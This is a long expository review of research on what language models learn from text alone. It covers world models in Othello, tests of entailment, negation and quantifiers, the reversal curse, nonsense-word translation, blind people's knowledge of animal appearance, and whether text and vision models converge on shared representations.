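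The notes are also text, so the main experiment links one symbol to another. The researchers say it is naturally a study of "symbol binding". The version with photographs comes closer to grounding, but it gives the model more than text.

### When prediction leads to the true structure

The Othello and taxi results suggest that whether a model learns the structure of its world depends largely on which situations its training data include. Random play eventually tests every rule, so a model that tracks the board incorrectly will make wrong predictions. Efficient routes and expert games test far fewer rules. More data of the same kind may not help, as the taxi model trained with traffic shows.

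The structure must also affect what comes next. The colour of one disc can decide which moves are legal for many turns, but a planet's own mass barely changes its path. In an intermediate case, Vafa and colleagues trained models to output Othello boards, and many of the boards had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right next moves. Highly accurate probes can miss such errors. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it will get at least one square wrong on nearly a quarter of boards.

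Even when a structure affects the next token, a shortcut may predict that token just as well. Late in an Othello game, a simple rule about empty squares might be enough to predict the next move, and ellipses are enough to predict ordinary orbits. Training penalizes the shortcut only if the data include cases where it fails. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, limiting the model's memory also removed the information that the alternative method needed.

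These small worlds are easier than language in several ways. Their rules never change, the true state is always well defined, and the model has nothing else to learn. A language model has to divide its capacity among thousands of subjects, and its training text comes from people who choose their words for a purpose, much as champion players choose their moves, rather than at random. But those people have very different purposes and describe the same facts in many ways, so a shortcut that works for one kind of text may fail on another.

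The experiments show that learning to predict sequences can produce more than a list of surface correlations. The Othello model represents the board internally and uses that representation to predict moves, even for positions that no game could reach. But we can't infer from these experiments whether a language model has learned any particular relation in English, since that depends on how often the relation matters in its training text and what else would predict the same words.

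These experiments also don't explain how tokens come to refer to particular things in the world. Othello's starting position and rules are symmetrical across the board's main diagonal. If someone reflected every random game across that diagonal, the tokens for squares A2 and B1 would trade places, but the statistics of the transcripts would stay the same. A model can therefore learn from the transcripts alone how all the squares are related, but not which of those two squares on a real board is A2.

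## Tests of entailment, negation and logic in trained language models

People can usually agree on whether one English sentence entails another, even though English has no rulebook like Othello's. Researchers can therefore check whether a model trained on ordinary text treats entailed sentences differently from others and handles words such as *not* and *all* correctly.

### An entailment test that works backwards

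In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried out the theorem about Gricean speakers on real models. They gave each pair of sentences x and y a score:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x, end) − log p(yy) + log p(y, end)

By the theorem, the score is zero if x entails y. For example, if "Some of the crops failed" is a hundredth as likely as the end of the text, both after "All of the crops failed" and after itself, the score is 0. If "The barn burned down" is as likely as the end of the text after "All of the crops failed", but only a hundredth as likely after itself, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. So entailed sentences should score lower than sentences that add something new.

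The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to the largest Llama-2, with 70 billion. Merrill and colleagues used almost 600,000 sentence pairs from four crowdsourced collections (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI), and five small sets that each tested one construction. On the four large collections, the score separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance or sentence length did. But the entailed pairs scored higher, the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

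Models that were better at predicting web text also separated the pairs better. Shared topics could explain some of this, because a sentence is more likely to follow another on the same subject, and entailed sentences are often on the same subject. The reversed score also worked on the set of passive sentences, which controls better for topic. For example, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and both passive sentences repeat a name from the first sentence.

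The score kept its predicted direction for *and* and *or*, and mostly did so for numbers. Few people would follow "I saw James" with "I saw James or Olivia", which is true but less informative.

### Why people write what they have already implied

To find out why the score was mostly reversed, Merrill and colleagues studied how often people write sentences that the preceding text entails. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers. They then used two classifiers and a manual check to find cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. The share ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection.

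A Gricean speaker would do this far less often. A typical sentence could easily convey 10 nats of information (about 14 bits), and such a speaker would be e¹⁰ times as likely to choose it as an equally long sentence that conveys nothing. At most about one in 22,000 sentences should therefore be entailed, which the paper rounds to one in 100,000.

About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, a Wikipedia article rules out alternative classifications for the fossil animal Glaucosaurus and then names the group it very likely belongs to.

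Repetition in case the reader missed something doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues derived a version of the score that cancels out this kind of repetition, and it was reversed as well. They had more success with the idea that an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to process. The score then becomes:

score = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

E(x, y) is the score for an ordinary Gricean speaker, and Δ(x, y) is how much less effort it takes to process y after hearing x. If x tends to explain y when it entails y, Δ(x, y) can be large enough to give entailed pairs the higher scores.

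This account predicts that a distracting sentence will lower the score, as when "James lives in Tokyo" comes between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". Distracting sentences did lower the score in the models with around 70 billion parameters, but less consistently in smaller ones. The account doesn't yet predict which constructions will be reversed. Some of the reversal might also come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from the way people write. For instance, transformers tend to copy earlier text, so they may overestimate how often people repeat a sentence.

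These results are good evidence that learning to predict text gives a model information about entailment, but they are also evidence against the theorem's assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. This weakens the theorem's most attractive implication, that someone who didn't know a language could work out its entailments from the probabilities of its texts. That person would need some examples with known answers to interpret the score, because its direction changes between constructions.

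### Why the strongest systems are a poor test

Today's best systems can reason. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A program checks every step of such a proof, so an argument that only sounds right would fail.

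But besides text prediction, developers train these systems with images, people's ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever produced answers that passed a check. Each check provides information about which reasoning works, somewhat like the oracle in the 2021 theorem by Merrill and colleagues. We can't tell from the finished proof whether this later training mainly brought out abilities the model had already learned from text or taught it new ones.

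Base models are a better test because they have been trained only to predict text. If a base model handles negation correctly, prediction was enough to teach it. A failure doesn't show that the text lacks the information, since a larger model might have extracted it, or the base model may have learned something that its most probable next word doesn't show.

### Negation

Language models have long handled negation poorly. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that models such as GPT-3 were often insensitive to negation. Larger models did as badly or worse, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions.

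Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied six models with around 7 billion parameters each, using base models to avoid the effects of later training. They gave the models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of two answers, in this case *frog* and *dog*.

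They also measured whether *not* shifted the probabilities in the right direction. Suppose *frog* is 20 times as likely as *dog* in the first prompt and twice as likely in the second. The model still gets the second prompt wrong, but *not* has had the right kind of effect. These are the results, in percent:

| Base model | Correct without *not* | Correct with *not* | Shift in the right direction | Correct with *not*, later attention blocked |
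|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The last column comes from an experiment on attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier words. Zhou and colleagues blocked most of the attention in the later layers, and accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model. They chose the starting layer that worked best for each model, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. Still, the result suggests that the later layers were adding a simple association between *amphibian* and *frog*, which partly undid what earlier layers had computed.

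The researchers traced how the middle layers of two of the models processed phrases like "not a gas". In more than 80% of examples, these layers promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as *solid*. Less often, they suppressed words related to the original concept.

These models therefore seem to have learned both the association between *amphibian* and *frog*, which is in the pair counts, and the effect of *not*, which isn't. In saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. This would make sense if the model learned the association before learning when to override it.

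The low accuracy also partly reflects the choice of answers. Neither a dog nor a cat is an amphibian, so a model could favour sensible answers such as *cat* and still rank *dog* below *frog*. Accuracy on negated prompts was much higher when Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and several wrong answers.

Negation still causes errors in models with later training. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight such models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one, in 39.7% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

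Models repeated the original answer more often when their confidence in it was higher. They also gave certain replacements more often than others, such as Paris for capitals, and were especially likely to fail when the usual replacement was the answer to be avoided.

These questions are odd, and a helpful reader might assume that *not* was a slip. But the researchers greatly reduced the errors by strengthening the models' existing response to *not*. They measured how *not* changed the probabilities of possible answers, increased that change until a different answer became the most probable, and trained Gemma 3 12B to match the result. After training, the model changed its answer in 96.6% of cases, up from 58.1%, on the kind of question used in training, and in 85.0%, up from 46.9%, on five other kinds. This fits the evidence from base models that the response to negation is often present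 but too weak.

### Quantifiers and broader conclusions

Quantifiers are words such as *all*, *some* and *few*. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that *all* and *some* have fixed truth conditions, while *many* and *few* depend on context. "Few A are B" is true when the number of As that are B is below a small threshold, which varies.

*Some* is harder to learn from text than its simple definition suggests. If every crop failed, then some crops failed, but people often use *some* to mean "some but not all". A learner that relied only on typical usage might conclude that *all* and *some* exclude each other.

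The quantifier set in the 2024 entailment study doesn't fully test this. It compared "Some of the crops failed" and "None of the crops failed" as continuations of "All of the crops failed". The models gave the entailed sentence the higher score, which counts as a reversed result. But the sentence with *none* is a contradiction, and the theory also predicts that contradictions score lower than entailed sentences. The result shows that models treat contradictions as unlikely, but not that they can distinguish an entailed sentence from one that is merely compatible. A harder test would start with "Some of the crops failed" and check whether models treat "All of the crops failed" as entailed.

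If x entails y, the laws of probability require y to be at least as probable as x. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested this rule and others on the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 model families. For implication and chains of implications, the smallest model in each family was the most consistent. Larger models gave lower probabilities to the broader conclusions.

This may happen because the models predict text better, not because they are worse at logic. The law applies to the probability that a sentence is true, but a language model learns how likely people are to write it. Someone who sees a dog in the garden will probably write "There's a dog in the garden", not "There's an animal in the garden", although the second sentence is true whenever the first is. A model that has learned this habit could break the law even if it has also learned that dogs are animals.

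### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" They found that models could usually make the same inference when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem is mainly in how training stores the fact, not a general inability to reverse a relation.

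Training a language model to predict *Bob* after words about Alice's husband doesn't necessarily make it more likely to predict *Alice* after words about Bob's wife. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes this failure to the way transformers represent concepts. A model receives only names as input, and may not connect its representation of Bob as an answer with its representation of Bob as the subject of a question. A table of pair counts doesn't have this problem, because *Alice* occurs near *Bob* as often as *Bob* occurs near *Alice*.

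Changing the training data can reduce this failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A one-billion-parameter model then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, up from almost none. The added sentences don't contain information about who is married to whom, so the original data already contained the information the model needed. The researchers also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with this kind of data.

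### Arguments with distracting content

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever the argument is about. "All flowers need water, and all roses need water, so all roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because the conclusion is true. Replacing *roses* with *tigers* makes the mistake obvious.

A learner that has only text might well confuse validity with plausibility. Most conclusions that people write down are valid and believable, or seem so to the writer, so a model rarely needs to separate the two to predict text. It can therefore do well on a test by relying on familiar content. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models did well on standard tests of which words refer to the same person or thing, but often failed when the context changed slightly.

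Human reasoning is also sensitive to content. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) notes that adults who can correctly define an even number still often mistake 798 for an odd one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes that both people and language models solve everyday causal problems by matching patterns in the problems' content, and reports that the best models outperform people. It suggests that these models have learned abstractions better suited to the task, possibly through later training. Sensitivity to content is therefore a poor reason to deny that a model reasons as people do, but it counts against the claim that the model has learned a purely formal logic.

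### Making sense of nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also tested how much meaning a text retains when random strings replace nearly all its nouns, verbs and other content words. They kept the word order, endings such as *-ed*, and function words such as *the* and *if*. Given a whole passage of this kind, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

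In a sports report published the same day as the test, the model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it got both teams wrong. The numbers and the surrounding grammar were enough to suggest American football.

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) ran a larger test with GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and transcribed speech. They used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar each translation was to its original. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. The score is fairly crude because a translation with the right gist but wrong details can score about the same as one with the wrong gist but some correct details.

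Memorization doesn't explain all of the model's translation scores. The highest score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen. But in nine matched pairs, unpublished student essays averaged 0.61 and familiar texts 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Replacing every content word with "BLANK" did not change the average score, although it also hid which words were the same. Structure and function words can therefore narrow down a passage's meaning considerably.

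The models already knew English, however, so these experiments don't show that someone could learn a language from its structure alone. When the same nonsense word always replaces the same English word, the relations among the words stay intact, and the model can match them to relations it already knows. Søgaard's radio matched colour words to colours in a similar way, but here both sides of the match are text.

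*The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language* also reports that base models can't do the task, and that only models trained in step-by-step reasoning do it well. A base model might fail because it hasn't learned to follow the instruction to translate. Either way, the successes show that the information is in the text, but they don't show that predicting text is enough to teach a model to use it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reverses the task by asking models to write stories in invented languages that keep most of English but replace, for example, all the nouns.

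People can do some of this too. Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a children's story of about 600 words in which nonsense had replaced the content words. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which stood for *cricket*, compared with none of the people who hadn't read the story.

The structure of a text often does not reveal the particular thing the text is about. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas disguised a recent online post by someone who had bought a kind of Dutch bacon, tasted it at home and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. The model recovered the shopping trip, the tasting and the worry, but identified the food as the seasoning MSG. When the researchers restored the word *Netherlands*, the model's answer changed to smoked beef.

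## Comparing text-derived structure with human perception and with vision models

We can judge what a system has learned from text against perception as well as logic, and perception is closer to the problem of reference. If the relations among words match the relations among colours, shapes or sounds, then text carries information that people normally get through their senses. People blind from birth are a good first case, because they learn about colour almost entirely from what others say.

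### Animals that people have never seen

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what 20 adults blind from birth knew about animals. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print for the sighted, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of people in each group who put both in the same pile. They then correlated these shares between the blind and sighted groups, and compared individuals with the sighted group:

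| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind individual and sighted group | Average sighted individual and sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Values in the last column are higher when sighted people describe their piles in few words and agree on those words. Blind people agreed with the sighted least about colour, even though colour is the easiest to describe. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have agreed with the sighted most about colour.

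Kim and colleagues conclude that the blind participants mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. Asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so most sighted people said "skin".

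This method doesn't work for colour. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, so knowing what kind of animal something is doesn't help much in predicting its colour.

### Descriptions, categories and word vectors

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that Kim and colleagues had dismissed text statistics too soon. The distances between the word vectors for the animals' names correlated with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals, though the vectors contained much less information about colour than about shape. The distances also partly reproduced the animals' evolutionary relationships. Someone who infers that ostriches have feathers must first learn that ostriches are birds, and word use contains evidence of that too.

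Lewis and colleagues found a similar result for verbs such as *twinkle* and *sparkle*. Blind and sighted people's similarity judgments for these words correlated at 0.90. The word vectors correlated at 0.63 with the blind group's judgments and at 0.59 with the sighted group's.

*Reply to Lewis et al.* (Kim and colleagues, 2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but did not accept that people acquire it by tracking which words occur together. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors on every dimension. The vectors also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as giving goldfish feathers. A learner who reasoned from the fact that a goldfish is a fish would avoid that mistake.

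The finding about colour has another possible explanation. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one, as in "white elephant". Only a quarter of all colour descriptions gave the typical colour. This is reporting bias again, since people may seldom mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. Poor knowledge of animal colours is therefore compatible with learning from descriptions.

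Ostarek and colleagues' objection removes much of the original argument against learning from descriptions, but it doesn't explain the mistaken answers about giraffes and hippos. Probably nobody told the participants that hippos are furry. Those mistakes make sense if people inferred an animal's appearance from its category and what members of that category look like. The information came through language either way, but extracting it took more than noticing which words occur together.

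Blind people also learn about the physical world through their other senses, so what they know about it is an uncertain guide to what text alone could teach. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* reports that blind and sighted people differed most on animals. When miming a word's meaning, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for objects they could pick up.

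### Why a storybook has many colours

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) studied a property that people rarely state. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. Having many colours helps the first object in each pair do its job, by attracting children or distinguishing flavours.

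The researchers compared each person's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants. The average correlation was 0.72 for the other sighted participants and 0.59 for the blind participants. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, but they gave different reasons. A sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said the books are for children and colours grab a child's attention.

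GPT-4's answers to the same questions had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of people in either group. For the differences within pairs, however, GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with the blind group's but only 0.23 with the sighted group's, a correlation that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if GPT-4 and the blind participants relied on similar information from language, while sighted people also remembered particular objects.

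The model's explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Its explanation of its estimate for the manual referred to "most I've seen", although the researchers used a version that accepts only text.

*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people blind from birth associate red with *hot* and blue with *cold*, much as sighted people do. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

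### Models and human ratings

Researchers can make the same comparison with a much wider range of sensations. They ask people to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes are, get a model's similarity for each pair, and correlate the two lists. This method compares only the similarities between sensations, so it doesn't matter that people experience red while a model has only numbers for it.

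Abdou and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to colour, and Marjieh and colleagues (2024) extended it to judgments in six sensory modalities. Hauptman and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that language models can reconstruct the relations between colours, such as red being closer to orange than to green. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss found in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly a colour goes with a concept also correlated strongly with people's ratings.

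It is less clear that GPT-4 learned this from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text, but Mukherjee and colleagues count GPT-4 among models that learn from both language and vision. A model that accepts only text as input may still have learned from images. GPT-4's developers also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. The older word vectors give weaker correlations, but we know they came from text alone.

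Agreement also depends on the kind of feature. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of words with people's and found that they agreed less on sensory features than on most others, and least on motor features, which concern how people use their bodies. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics: Meaning Through Culture and Interaction*, suggest a possible reason when they discuss why word vectors do badly on verbs. Several people can see the same lemon and talk about it, but how an action feels to perform is less public, so people may write less about it.

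### Matching two spaces without labels

In all these comparisons, the researcher already knows to pair the model's vector for *red* with people's ratings of red. Someone trying to solve the problem of reference can't assume such pairings. Roads and Love proposed in 2020 that a learner could find them by matching two whole systems of concepts, using only the relations within each.

Suppose that a text model gives three colour words these distances, and a camera gives three unlabelled patches of colour these:

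| Words | Distance | Patches | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 1.0 | A, B | 1.2 |
| orange, green | 3.0 | B, C | 2.9 |
| red, green | 4.0 | A, C | 4.1 |

A simple method tries every way m of assigning words to patches and chooses the one that minimises:

Σ [d_text(i, j) − d_camera(m(i), m(j))]², summed over pairs of words i and j

If *red* is A, *orange* is B and *green* is C, the total is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Swapping *red* and *green* raises it to 6.86. The correct assignment fits far better, even though nobody has labeled any of the patches.

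Three words allow only six assignments, but the 30 animals in Kim and colleagues' study would allow more than 10³², so practical methods search for a good match instead of trying every assignment. One approach, cycle consistency, learns to translate vectors from one space to the other and back, adjusting the translation until each vector returns close to where it started.

Jha and colleagues (2025) used cycle consistency to translate between the embedding spaces of different text models without paired examples. This is strong evidence that separately trained models learn similar structure. But both spaces come from text, so the result doesn't show whether that structure matches what people see. Schnaus and colleagues (2025) matched words with pictures without paired examples, but only on collections with at most 100 categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026)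 argue that results from such restricted settings don't scale to ordinary images and text.

### Do text and vision models converge?

Blind matching can work on a large scale only if the two spaces have similar enough structure. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

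Their main test used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model represents each image as a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each item i, the researchers find the k items nearest to it in each space and measure the overlap:

score = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

N_image(i) is the set of nearest images and N_text(i) is the set of nearest captions. With k = 10, a score of 0.2 means that the two sets share, on average, two of their ten neighbours. Unlike blind matching, this test uses the known pairing of images and captions. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

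Some measures of similarity are misleading without a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on CKA, a widely used similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained models. So a high score can come from the networks' design rather than from what they have learned.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models score higher. Vectors with more coordinates look more alike by chance when there are few samples. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a larger model has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which image and recalculating the best score. They then counted only the part of the real score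 that exceeded what shuffled pairs usually produced.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

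You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, doubted that conclusion about the overall arrangement because the measures being compared differ in two ways. Shared neighbours depend on which items are close together locally, while CKA depends on numerical similarities across the whole space. The team therefore connected all the items in each space by the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that both networks contained. This measure covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. After correction, it also rose with model capability, but the trend weakened when links also had to have similar lengths.

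The blind matching method in the colour example relies on distances, which is where text and vision agree least. A method that used only which items are neighbours might do better.

### How fine the agreement is

In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. If the set contains only a few cars, they will be neighbours in both a vision model and a language model because no other items are more similar. In a set of millions, a car photo's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be another car photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

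Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding more items. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model was 0.135 among 1,024 items and only 0.008 among 15 million. That is still far above chance, but most of the remaining matches in the larger sets seem to have been near-duplicates. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so the added data alone doesn't explain the drop. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between text and vision stayed stable as the set grew.

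Gröger and colleagues also count about the nearest 1% of items as local neighbours, so their result supports agreement on broad kinds of things more than on fine detail.

Koepke and colleagues then gave language models detailed descriptions of each image, 100 to 500 words long. Agreement with the vision model improved but soon levelled off. On a measure that compares the order of all pairwise distances, it reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between good vision models. Within single categories, however, it reached 77% to 85%. The within-category result doesn't fit easily with their conclusion that text and vision share only broad structure. A short caption may leave out most of what distinguishes one photograph of a dog from another, and a longer one can include some of it.

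More direct evidence comes from changing a model's description of an image. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction inside a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word. It then maps such directions into a vision-language model using a single rotation fitted on a subset of words. Adding a rotated direction to one region of an image changed which object the second model named in that region, but not elsewhere. The second model can therefore use the shared structure, so the structure is more than a statistical resemblance. But fitting the rotation required known pairs of words, and the second model had already learned from text as well as images.

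### What a match can establish about reference

Blind matching is a good answer to the claim that nobody can learn what words refer to without seeing words and things together. As with Søgaard's radio, the camera fixes the distances between the patches independently of the text, so the method avoids Newman's and Putnam's arguments.

The second space has to be perceptual, though. Replacing the camera with another text model wouldn't help, even if the two spaces had exactly the same shape, because neither space would be connected to colours.

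Even a match with a perceptual space may not settle what a state inside a model represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that convergence could partly reflect spurious correlations, and that the convergence hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for determining what a state represents. For example, a text model and a vision model might both group cows with green fields. Their agreement wouldn't tell us whether a shared state represented cows or cows in fields. Testing both models on a cow on a beach would be more informative than another similarity score.

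Fine distinctions are also a problem. A learner that matched text with vision only by broad category could connect *bird* with pictures of birds but confuse *crow* with *raven*.

### Why text mirrors perception at all

Models without bodies or senses reproduce many of people's judgments about meaning, even though the senses seem essential to how people understand words. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call this the "distributional paradox". The simplest explanation is that what people see affects both their judgments about meaning and what they write.

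Contreras Kallens and Christiansen propose that the paradox comes from confusing the meanings of words in a community with the concepts in an individual's mind. One person's concept of a cat may include the feel of a particular pet, and another's may include an allergy. These private associations differ too much to explain how the two people understand each other. They share experience of how people use the word, and distributional models capture this shared pattern. Like Baggio and Murphy, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen draw on Strawson, and they treat a word's meaning as general directions for using it.

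Contreras Kallens and Christiansen also argue that languages evolve culturally. Each generation learns its language from examples, and patterns that people find hard to learn or useless for communication tend to disappear. Over time, a language comes to fit the minds and needs of its speakers, including the distinctions they perceive. They therefore describe language as partially "grounded by proxy", since its patterns reflect bodily experience that a model doesn't have.

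This proposal, which they call tentative, explains more about why languages have the words they do than a common cause does. It is harder to test, because both explanations predict that colour words will be arranged much as colours are. The explanations differ more clearly over how such patterns arise. If learning and communication shape the patterns, languages should gradually lose distinctions that speakers can see but find hard to learn or have little use for. Comparing languages at different times could show this loss, which a comparison between a single language model and a vision model can't.

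Text reflects what people do with things as well as how they look. When Redington and Chater grouped words by their neighbours in speech to young children, *playdough* ended up among the foods, probably because small children often eat it.
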